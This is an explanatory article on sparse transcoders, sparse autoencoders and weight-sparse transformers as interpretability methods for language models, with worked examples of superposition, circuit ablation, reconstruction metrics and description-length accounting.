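# Sparse transcoders and weight-sparse transformers as ways to find readable features in language models

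## Why single neurons in a language model are hard to read

Sparse transcoders and weight-sparse transformers are two methods for making the inside of a language model readable. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its designers choose the training procedure, but training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those weights compute. Studying individual neurons, the obvious place to start, mostly fails for language models.

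### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token position, typically several hundred to several thousand numbers long. This vector is the residual stream, and its coordinates are its channels. Each layer of the model has an attention part and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both read the vector and add their output back to it. With h for the vector that enters the layer:

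h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every part only adds, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive form as central, since it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. (The equations leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each part reads it.)

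Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it gives every earlier position a weight, then adds up the information it copies from them, scaled by those weights. In "The keys to the cabinet are", attention can copy the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet", the position before "are".

The MLP layer works on each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is

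out = W_out · act(W_in · x)

Here x is the vector that the layer reads, and the matrices W_in and W_out have one row and one column per neuron, respectively. The nonlinear function act is applied to each neuron's value separately. A common example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron measures how far x points along its row of W_in, passes the result through act, and adds its column of W_out, scaled by that output, to the residual stream. There are usually several times as many neurons as channels.

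Neurons look like the natural unit because the activation function is applied to each one separately. Mixing two neurons' values before that step would change what the layer computes. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its channels in the same way.

### Polysemantic neurons

Most neurons in a language model do not stand for a single concept. If they did, a person could read an MLP layer as a list of the concepts present at that point in the text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an imagined polysemantic neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A reader who saw this neuron active would learn very little, and switching it off would disturb the model's handling of all four.

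Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how hard single neurons are to read in small models they trained on children's stories. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Neurons in ordinary models scored between 0.565 and 0.667, depending on the width of the MLP layers. In a model where only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at a time, neurons scored 0.866.

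Unreadable neurons thus result from how models are usually built, and a different design can largely avoid them. The same study trained an ordinary, narrower MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the readable neurons. These models had only five layers and were trained on very simple text, so the figure may not hold for large models, but it gives an idea of how much neurons can mix.

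### Superposition

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The hypothesis is that a language model gives each concept its own direction in a space with d dimensions, and stores more than d concepts. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in such a space, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap.

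*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, which has three concepts in two dimensions. Concepts A, B and C are represented by arrows of length 1 on a clock face, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The model records a concept by adding its arrow to the vector, and reads a concept by measuring how far the vector lies along that arrow. Any two of the arrows have an overlap (a dot product) of −½, so each concept that is present also disturbs the readings of the other two, which is called interference.

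| Concepts present | Raw readings for A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel to zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one with no concepts present.

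Suppose the two neurons are the vertical and horizontal axes of the clock. The vertical neuron responds positively to A and negatively to B and C. The horizontal neuron responds to B and C with opposite signs. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though the three concepts are stored in orderly directions.

Representing concepts in overlapping directions can reduce a model's error when the concepts are rare. Shi and colleagues show this with two concepts that share a single dimension, one represented by positive values and the other by negative values. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A model that stores one concept and always reports the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. A model that stores both and reads them with ReLU makes errors only when both are present, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing both therefore gives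 a lower error whenever p is below one half, and the error is 50 times smaller for concepts that appear once in a hundred tokens. Most nameable concepts are much rarer than that in ordinary text.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. For example, two concepts can have directions at right angles in a space with two neurons, with no overlap, and both neurons will still be polysemantic if those directions are turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues also point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whether the hypothesis is true affects how many directions there are to find, but in either case researchers need to look for directions, which may not line up with any neuron.

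### Sparse autoencoders and their limit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. Researchers collect a large number of activation vectors x from one place in a model and train a small separate network to rebuild each vector from itself:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The middle vector z has many more entries than x, and training pushes most of them to zero by minimising

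‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but the count has no useful gradient for gradient descent. Some later SAEs keep only the k largest entries.

Each entry of z is called a feature. It reads the direction given by its row of W_enc and writes the direction given by its column of W_dec. In the clock-face example, the SAE is trained only on a cloud of points and must recover the three arrows that generated them. In real models, many SAE features are much closer to monosemantic than neurons are.

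The difficulty begins when someone wants to know how one feature leads to another. An SAE describes the vector at one place, while an MLP layer turns one vector into another through a nonlinear step that the SAE leaves out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, spell out the consequence. Take a feature before the MLP layer that writes direction d, and a feature after it that reads direction e. By the chain rule, a small increase in the first changes the input to the second at the rate

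e · W_out · D(x) · W_in · d

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of act at each neuron. For ReLU that slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Which neurons are active depends on the text, so D(x) changes from one input to the next and researchers have to calculate the whole expression afresh each time. Nor can they shorten the job by checking a handful of neurons, because SAE features tend to be spread over a very large number of them.

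For example, a test on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. That test doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature on other inputs, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general figure but loses how much the connection matters on any one of them.

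### Circuits, and how to test them

These researchers are looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of nodes and the edges between them that together produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Nodes can be as large as whole attention heads or MLP layers, or as small as single neurons, channels or features. Edges are the connections through which one node affects another. A circuit made of whole MLP layers is easy to find but shows little of what happens inside them.

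A neuron that is hard to describe in words can still be a good indicator of where a computation happens. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has hundreds of thousands of them.

The standard way to test a circuit is ablation, which means switching components off and seeing how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If a channel's activation is near 3 whatever the text, setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs they never received in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with what the channel contributes to the task.

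Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of texts, which removes only the part that varies from text to text. The result can therefore depend on which reference set is used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* averages over altered versions of the task's own prompts, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the Python code they trained their models on.

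Ablation supports two quite different claims. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is necessary if, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines the term, ablating the circuit itself removes the behaviour. Arora and colleagues put both on one scale. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, for instance how much higher the model rates "are" than "is". For any set of components S that stays switched on, the score is

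(m(S) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

A sufficient circuit scores close to 1 when it runs alone. If the circuit is necessary, the model scores close to 0 without it.

Korznikov and colleagues test a circuit in their sparse model by setting neuron activations to zero (zero ablation) and measuring what fraction of the original probability remains. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95% of that probability when only 11 MLP neurons are left on, and 20% when only those 11 are switched off. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient and mostly necessary for the prediction, though some other part of the model can supply about a fifth of the original probability without it.

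Components often have one of these properties without the other. If two components carry the same information, either may be sufficient and neither is necessary. Components can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large, but ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the score to below 0.1 in every model. This shows that those edges were necessary, but it does not show that they were the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues judge that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

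### Two routes, and three kinds of sparsity

Two methods give better nodes than raw neurons and avoid the SAE's problem with MLP layers. One leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a transcoder to it, which is a wide, sparsely active network that predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Transcoders work on existing models but only approximate them.

The other approach is to train the model itself to have few connections. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. Researchers can then read the model's own parts instead of those of a substitute. But someone has to train a new model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for the capability it yields, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

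Transcoders and weight-sparse transformers are both called sparse, but the word refers to activations in the first and weights in the second. When weights are sparse, most of them are zero, and a connection with zero weight is missing for every input. When activations are sparse, only a few units are active on each token, but different tokens activate different units, and every unit may still connect to every channel. SAEs, transcoders and the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained have sparse activations and dense weights. The models of Gao and colleagues have sparse weights and mildly sparse activations, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero.

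Mixture-of-experts models are a third case, and they are easy to confuse with weight-sparse models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them to save computation. Almost all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as dense. Korznikov and colleagues say that the units in the active experts remain polysemantic.

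## What a sparse decomposition costs and how the cost is counted

Making a model readable has several drawbacks, and a method can reduce one by making another worse. For example, a transcoder with fewer active features per token needs a larger dictionary or imitates the MLP layer less accurately. Researchers measure the number of active units, the size of the dictionary or model, the loss of accuracy, the number of edges a person has to read, and the compute used. Compute can outweigh the rest, since Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar capability.

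### Active units and edges

L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a list of numbers. A transcoder's L0 is the average number of features active on a token, which Dunefsky and colleagues measure by running the transcoder over a large body of text. It can't be compared with the L0 of a weight-sparse transformer, which is the number of nonzero weights in the whole model and doesn't depend on the text.

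A low activation L0 still leaves many edges. In a 12-layer model with a transcoder at every layer and 32 active features in each, any active feature can affect any active feature in a later layer. There are 66 pairs of layers and 1,024 pairs of features for each, so a single token position has 67,584 possible direct edges, not counting paths through attention. Most are weak and researchers drop them, which adds a further approximation. In a weight-sparse model, most of the possible edges are absent.

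A transcoder with a low L0 still takes a lot of compute to run, because finding the 32 active features normally requires calculating the activation of every feature in the dictionary.

### Lost accuracy

The most direct measure of accuracy compares the transcoder's output with the layer's. Write y for the MLP layer's output, ŷ for the transcoder's prediction and ȳ for the average output over the dataset. The fraction of variance unexplained is

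FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where E is an average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy. A value of 1 means the transcoder does no better than giving the average output every time, and values above 1 are possible.

FVU covers one layer in isolation. To measure the effect on the model's predictions, researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP layer and run the rest of the model as usual. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and q is the new one, the KL divergence is

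KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum over all tokens t. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the original model gives "are" a probability of 0.5, "were" 0.4 and "is" 0.1, and that the modified model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.1 · ln ¼, or about 0.42.

A third measure is the rise in next-token loss, where the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "are", the loss in this example is 0.69 for both the original and the modified model, so the rise is zero, even though the modified model is four times as likely to choose the singular verb. The rise in loss and the KL divergence get closer when averaged over a lot of text. They would be equal if next tokens occurred with the probabilities that the original model assigns.

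A rise in loss is hard to judge without a scale, and the choice of scale greatly affects how large the rise looks. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. On a common scale, where 0% is the loss with the residual stream set to zero and 100% is the original loss, the SAE scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and the loss with the SAE was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Dunefsky and colleagues use a milder worst case for their transcoders, replacing the MLP layer's output with its average.

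A transcoder can have a low FVU but a high KL, or the reverse, because FVU weights each direction by how much the output varies along it, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variation. Suppose an MLP output has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second to choose between "is" and "are". A transcoder that loses the second direction has an FVU of only 0.01, but the model can no longer reliably choose the right verb. Losing the first direction instead would give an FVU of 0.99 without affecting the choice.

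Reconstruction error does not fully determine how much a sparse replacement changes a model's predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that SAEs that keep only the k largest features gave a lower next-token loss than other SAEs with the same squared error. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a layer's own most active neurons, with a small trained correction, had lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

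### Frontier plots

A single transcoder gives one combination of sparsity and accuracy, so researchers train several with different sparsity penalties and plot L0 against FVU, KL or loss. A point is on the frontier if any point that is better on one axis is worse on the other. By this measure, one method is better than another if its error is lower at every L0. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how many active features a reader will accept.

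Dunefsky and colleagues drew such plots for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. In all three models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs trained on the same layers' outputs. However, the team tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, so the comparison may favour transcoders somewhat.

Gao and colleagues plot the capability of weight-sparse models against their interpretability. They measure capability by the loss on the pretraining data, and interpretability by the number of edges in the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss on a task, averaged over 20 simple Python tasks. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model larger improves this tradeoff.

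Sparsity-accuracy plots leave out dictionary size, even though a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token (an L0 of 1). It could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but those features wouldn't show how the vectors are built.

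### Counting the cost in bits

Counting everything in bits is one way to include dictionary size. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, then lists which features are active on each token and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits sent. By the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the shortest one whose error stays within a chosen limit.

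With D features in the dictionary and B bits for each activation's strength, the cost per token is at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D)

since log₂ D bits are enough to name any one feature. The order of the names carries no information, so the exact number of bits needed to name them is a little lower, log₂ C(D, L0), where C(D, L0) is the number of ways to choose L0 features out of D.

A transcoder for one MLP layer of GPT-2 small might have 16,384 features, with exactly 32 active on each token. Identifying the active features takes log₂ C(16384, 32), or about 330 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 256 bits. The alternative is to list the activations of all 3,072 neurons in the layer.

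| Description | Bits per token | Weights to store once |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | 24,576 | 4.7 million |
| 32 of 16,384 features | 586 | 25.2 million |

The transcoder cuts the number of bits needed to describe each token's activations by a factor of about 42, but raises the number needed once, to store the weights, by a factor of about 5. At 8 bits per weight, the extra weights take 164 million bits, and the shorter code saves that many after about 6,800 tokens. That is very little text for a computer, but a person has much more work to do up front, because a list of 32 features is useful only to someone who knows what those features mean.

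The 586 bits also leave out the reconstruction error. Suppose the transcoder has an FVU of 0.2 and the receiver needs 0.01. If the error looks like random noise spread evenly over the 768 channels, correcting it takes 384 · log₂ 20, or about 1,660 bits, by the standard formula for Gaussian noise. This brings the transcoder's total to about 2,250 bits. By the same formula, and with the same even spread, sending the whole output vector to that accuracy without a dictionary would take about 2,550 bits, so most of the apparent saving disappears. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which applies description length to features of an image model, counts the bits for both the error and the dictionary, and divides the dictionary's bits among the tokens it serves.

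Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three descriptions of GPT-2's activations. An SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 channels directly needs 5,376. The third description is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, for which the paper gives 13,993 bits. This seems to be a slip: the paper's own formula adds the 7 bits to the 1,999 needed to name an entry, which gives 2,006, while multiplying them gives the printed figure. The SAE is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin over the giant dictionary. (It also has the advantage of being allowed a 7% error.)

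Description length and L0 can rank dictionaries differently. Suppose two concepts occur independently, each on 10% of tokens. With one feature for each, the average L0 is 0.2, and recording which features are active takes 0.94 bits per token. Then add a third feature for "both", and let the first two be active only when their concept appears alone. L0 falls to 0.19, but the description length rises to 0.95 bits. Adding such a feature always lowers L0, even when it represents no new concept. If the two concepts instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the third feature is worth adding because it reduces the description length to 0.60 bits.

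Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The features with the shortest description looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and they judged by eye which features made sense.

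The same counting works for weights. Describing a weight-sparse model includes recording which of its N weights are nonzero, which Gao and colleagues estimate takes roughly L0 · log N bits. The order of the positions again doesn't matter, so when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the exact number is about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, whatever the size of the model. With 8 bits for each value, a model with a billion weights, a million of them nonzero, takes about 19.4 million bits. Storing all billion weights would take 8 billion bits, and a dense model with only a million weights would take 8 million.

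A sparse model takes more bits to describe than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, because the description must also specify which connections exist. Doubling the total number of weights, N, while keeping the number of nonzero weights, L0, fixed adds about one bit per nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues use this extra freedom in placing connections to help explain why larger models with the same L0 have both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

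### Short codes that are unreadable or wrong

A short explanation can be unreadable, like a compressed computer file, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader would have to consider combinations of features, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs alone.

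Even a code whose features add up in this way can mix concepts. If two concepts always occur together, one feature for the pair is as accurate as two separate features and halves the L0. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this in artificial data where they know the true concepts. They score each feature by how closely it lines up with its nearest concept, and find that forcing features to be monosemantic raises the number of active features, the error, or both. Their proof that this penalty can be greater than zero assumes that concepts are at right angles to each other and that features are simple sums of them, so it gives no figure for real models. It does help explain why an optimiser rewarded only for sparsity and accuracy may learn mixed features.

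A dictionary whose features mix concepts can score better on a frontier plot than the correct dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 concepts, with 11 present at a time on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 active features at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the 50 true directions under the same limit. The trained SAE had a lower error because it blended concepts that tend to occur together, so one active feature could cover part of several concepts. When the researchers allowed 11 active features, training recovered the true directions.

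They also prove that when L0 is below the true number of concepts, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there moves away from it. They think the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low. Transcoders probably have the same problem because their training objective is similar, but these experiments covered only SAEs.

Setting L0 correctly may not be enough to recover the true features in harder cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance (an FVU of 0.29) but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

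## How a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, and how readable its features are

A transcoder can have the same architecture as an SAE, and differs only in being trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output instead of its own input. Other researchers had suggested the idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study it in detail, in 2024, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### From input to output

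Let x be the vector that the MLP layer reads at one token position. The transcoder computes

z = act(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

A transcoder uses the same formulas as an SAE. The bias b_enc shifts each feature's reading, so a feature with a strongly negative bias activates only when its reading is large. The function act, which is ReLU in the original design, sets most of the results to zero. The transcoder predicts the layer's output by adding the active features' output vectors to a constant vector b_dec.

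To train a transcoder, researchers run the language model on a lot of text without changing the model, and record x and MLP(x) at each position. They then adjust the transcoder's weights by gradient descent to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term, called an L1 penalty, rewards sparsity as it does in an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on 60 million tokens of web text. Each training run took from half an hour for GPT-2 small to three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B. Researchers now train on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

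A feature's encoder vector, its row of W_enc, determines when the feature activates. Its decoder vector, the matching column of W_dec, determines what the feature adds to the residual stream. In an SAE both vectors describe the same activation, so they usually point in similar directions. In a transcoder the encoder vector applies to the MLP layer's input and the decoder vector to its output, so the two can be quite different. For example, a feature could activate when the last word was a city and add the information that the name of a country may follow, which makes it more like a rule than a label. The dot product of a decoder vector with the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer gives a connection strength that doesn't depend on the text, which makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits.

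Most readability tests cover only when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder. A good score doesn't show that what the feature adds to the transcoder's output also makes sense.

### A three-feature example

A layer with two channels and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that x is (1, 0) in French text, (0, 1) in medical text and (−1, −1) in computer code, and that French medical text gives the sum of the first two, (1, 1). The layer's neurons are

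n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which writes (0, 2)

n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), which writes (2, 0)

The neuron n₁ is active in French text and in code, and n₂ is active in medical text and in code, so both are polysemantic. A transcoder with three features and no biases can separate the concepts:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁), which writes (0, 2)

z₂ = ReLU(x₂), which writes (2, 0)

z₃ = ReLU(−½x₁ − ½x₂), which writes (2, 2)

| Text | x | Neurons | MLP output | Features | Transcoder output |
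|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, 2) | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 2) |
| Medical | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | (2, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Code | (−1, −1) | 1, 1 | (2, 2) | 0, 0, 1 | (2, 2) |
| French medical | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | (2, 2) |

On French, medical and code text, the transcoder reproduces the MLP layer's output exactly, with only one feature active at a time. The code feature reads (−½, −½) and writes in the opposite direction, (2, 2). Such a feature would be useless in an SAE because it would push the reconstruction away from the input.

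The transcoder fails on French medical text. Each neuron in the original layer has a negative weight that switches it off when the other concept is present, so the layer outputs nothing. The transcoder has no such inhibition, so it produces the same output as for code. The squared error on this text is 8, but if French medical text makes up 1 token in 1,000 and the other three kinds are equally common, the average error is 0.008 and the FVU is below 0.005.

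A transcoder that copied the two neurons would make no errors, but it would average about 1.33 active units per token instead of 1, because code needs both neurons. Training that rewards sparsity can therefore favour the less accurate transcoder.

### Ways to keep the activations sparse

The L1 penalty in the loss above has some awkward side effects. Dividing every activation by 10 and multiplying every decoder vector by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the penalty ten times smaller, so implementations usually fix the length of the decoder vectors. The penalty also makes activations too weak. Take a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1, whose correct activation is a. Training minimises

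(a − z)² + λz

and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. The feature comes out too weak by λ/2, and if a is less than λ/2 it doesn't activate at all. Nor does λ fix the number of active features directly, so researchers have to try several values and see what L0 they get.

TopK avoids both the shrinkage and the guesswork. It keeps the k largest entries of W_enc · x + b_enc and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses TopK with k set to 32, 64 or 128. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens and only the average is fixed.

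JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. If three features have readings of 0.2, 0.9 and 3, ReLU leaves all three active, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the 0.9 and the 3. The number of active features can vary from token to token, without an L1 penalty shrinking their readings. But a small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so gradient descent needs an approximation to adjust the threshold.

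The choice can affect which features training finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared the methods on artificial data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, an SAE with TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one with BatchTopK recovered only 3. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK was the only one of the four designs to avoid the very low recovery rates described earlier, but it still found only 43% of the features, mostly the most common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, so these results are weak grounds for preferring it.

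### Width and dead features

Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 features for every channel of the model. A transcoder for GPT-2 small therefore has 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in each of its MLP layers. Paulo and colleagues used up to 131,072 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 2,304 channels. A transcoder of that size has about 604 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Transcoders for all 26 layers would have about 15.7 billion, several times as many as the model itself.

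A wider dictionary has room for rarer and more specific concepts, but a specific feature can keep a general one from activating where it should, a problem called feature absorption. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has a feature for the word "lion", the general feature may stay inactive on "lion", so a reader who expects it to activate on every word that starts with L will be wrong. They found absorption about as often in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy.

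Dead features, which never or almost never activate, can also waste some of the width. If a feature's reading is negative on every token, ReLU outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so gradient descent gets no signal for changing the feature. With TopK, the same happens to a feature that is never in the top k. Researchers can reset dead features to new directions during training, or add a loss term that trains them to predict the remaining error. Dunefsky and colleagues did not reset dead features, and Paulo and colleagues did not add the loss term.

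Even a wide dictionary can have few dead features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that only about 0.1% of features were dead in its fully trained SAEs, which had at least 73,728 features each. It counts a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than one token in a million.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder has only k active features on any one token, which limits what it can do. As long as the same features stay active, a change in the input affects the output only through k terms, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Together these terms form a matrix of rank at most k. The corresponding matrix for the MLP layer, W_out · D(x) · W_in, can have a rank as high as the number of channels.

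Suppose part of what an MLP layer in GPT-2 small does is output half of its input. This computation is simple, but the model has 768 channels, so a transcoder would need at least 768 active features to reproduce it exactly. A transcoder with 32 active features can only approximate it, and would have fewer features left for the rest of what the layer does.

Paulo and colleagues therefore added a path that goes around the features:

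TC(x) = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + W_skip · x + b_dec

This is called a skip transcoder. W_skip is a matrix with one row and one column per channel, and together with the constant b_dec it forms an affine map. Training starts with W_dec and W_skip at zero and b_dec at the layer's average output, so at first the transcoder gives the same output for every token. As training proceeds, the skip path can learn the part of the layer's behaviour that is close to linear, which leaves the features to model the rest.

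Adding a skip connection to the transcoder made the replacement more accurate in every model tested. With 32 active features per token, replacing an MLP layer with a skip transcoder raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE that reconstructs the same layer's output. For Llama 3.2 1B, the loss rose by 1.00% with the skip transcoder and 1.50% with the SAE.

Transcoders without the skip path have matched SAEs in accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a transcoder has a harder task than an SAE, because it is not given the vector it has to produce. The original experiments still found plain transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trained both on an image generator, found that transcoders had similar or slightly lower errors in all six of its comparisons at equal L0. But on Pythia-160M, Paulo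 and colleagues found that a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for an SAE. With 64 active features instead of 32, the plain transcoder raised it by 1.46%. Extra active features should not make a transcoder less accurate, so something other than the architecture, such as a poor training run, may explain part of this result.

The skip path adds computation that L0 doesn't count. In GPT-2 small, W_skip would contain about 590,000 weights, nearly all of them nonzero and used on every token. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting W_skip to later work, so some of the improvement in accuracy comes from a part of the transcoder that nobody has yet explained.

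### Comparing features by hand

Dunefsky and colleagues tested readability with a blind comparison. They took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, which is also the transcoder's input. The two had nearly the same sparsity (44 active features per token for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE) and nearly the same effect on the model's loss. A rater went through the features in shuffled order, without knowing which network each came from, and noted whether the passages that activated it most had a pattern.

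| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With only 50 features on each side, chance could easily produce the difference between 41 and 38. The result suggests that transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features.

The readable features differed more in kind than in number. Of the SAE's 38, 16 seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. One example is a feature for "oc" in the middle of a word. Such features are easy to describe but show little about how the model uses context.

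The rater saw only the passages with the highest activations, so a feature could still pass if it responded to one thing in those passages but to a mixture of things at lower activations.

### Automated scoring

Nobody can interpret tens of thousands of features per layer by hand, so researchers now use language models for most of this work. The usual test is like the one Korznikov and colleagues ran on neurons: an explainer model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and a scorer model uses only that description to predict where the feature activates in new text. A feature that responds to several unrelated things should score poorly, because no short description covers them all.

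The test has three common forms. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description. In simulation, the scorer estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. Guessing scores 50% in detection and fuzzing and 0 in simulation.

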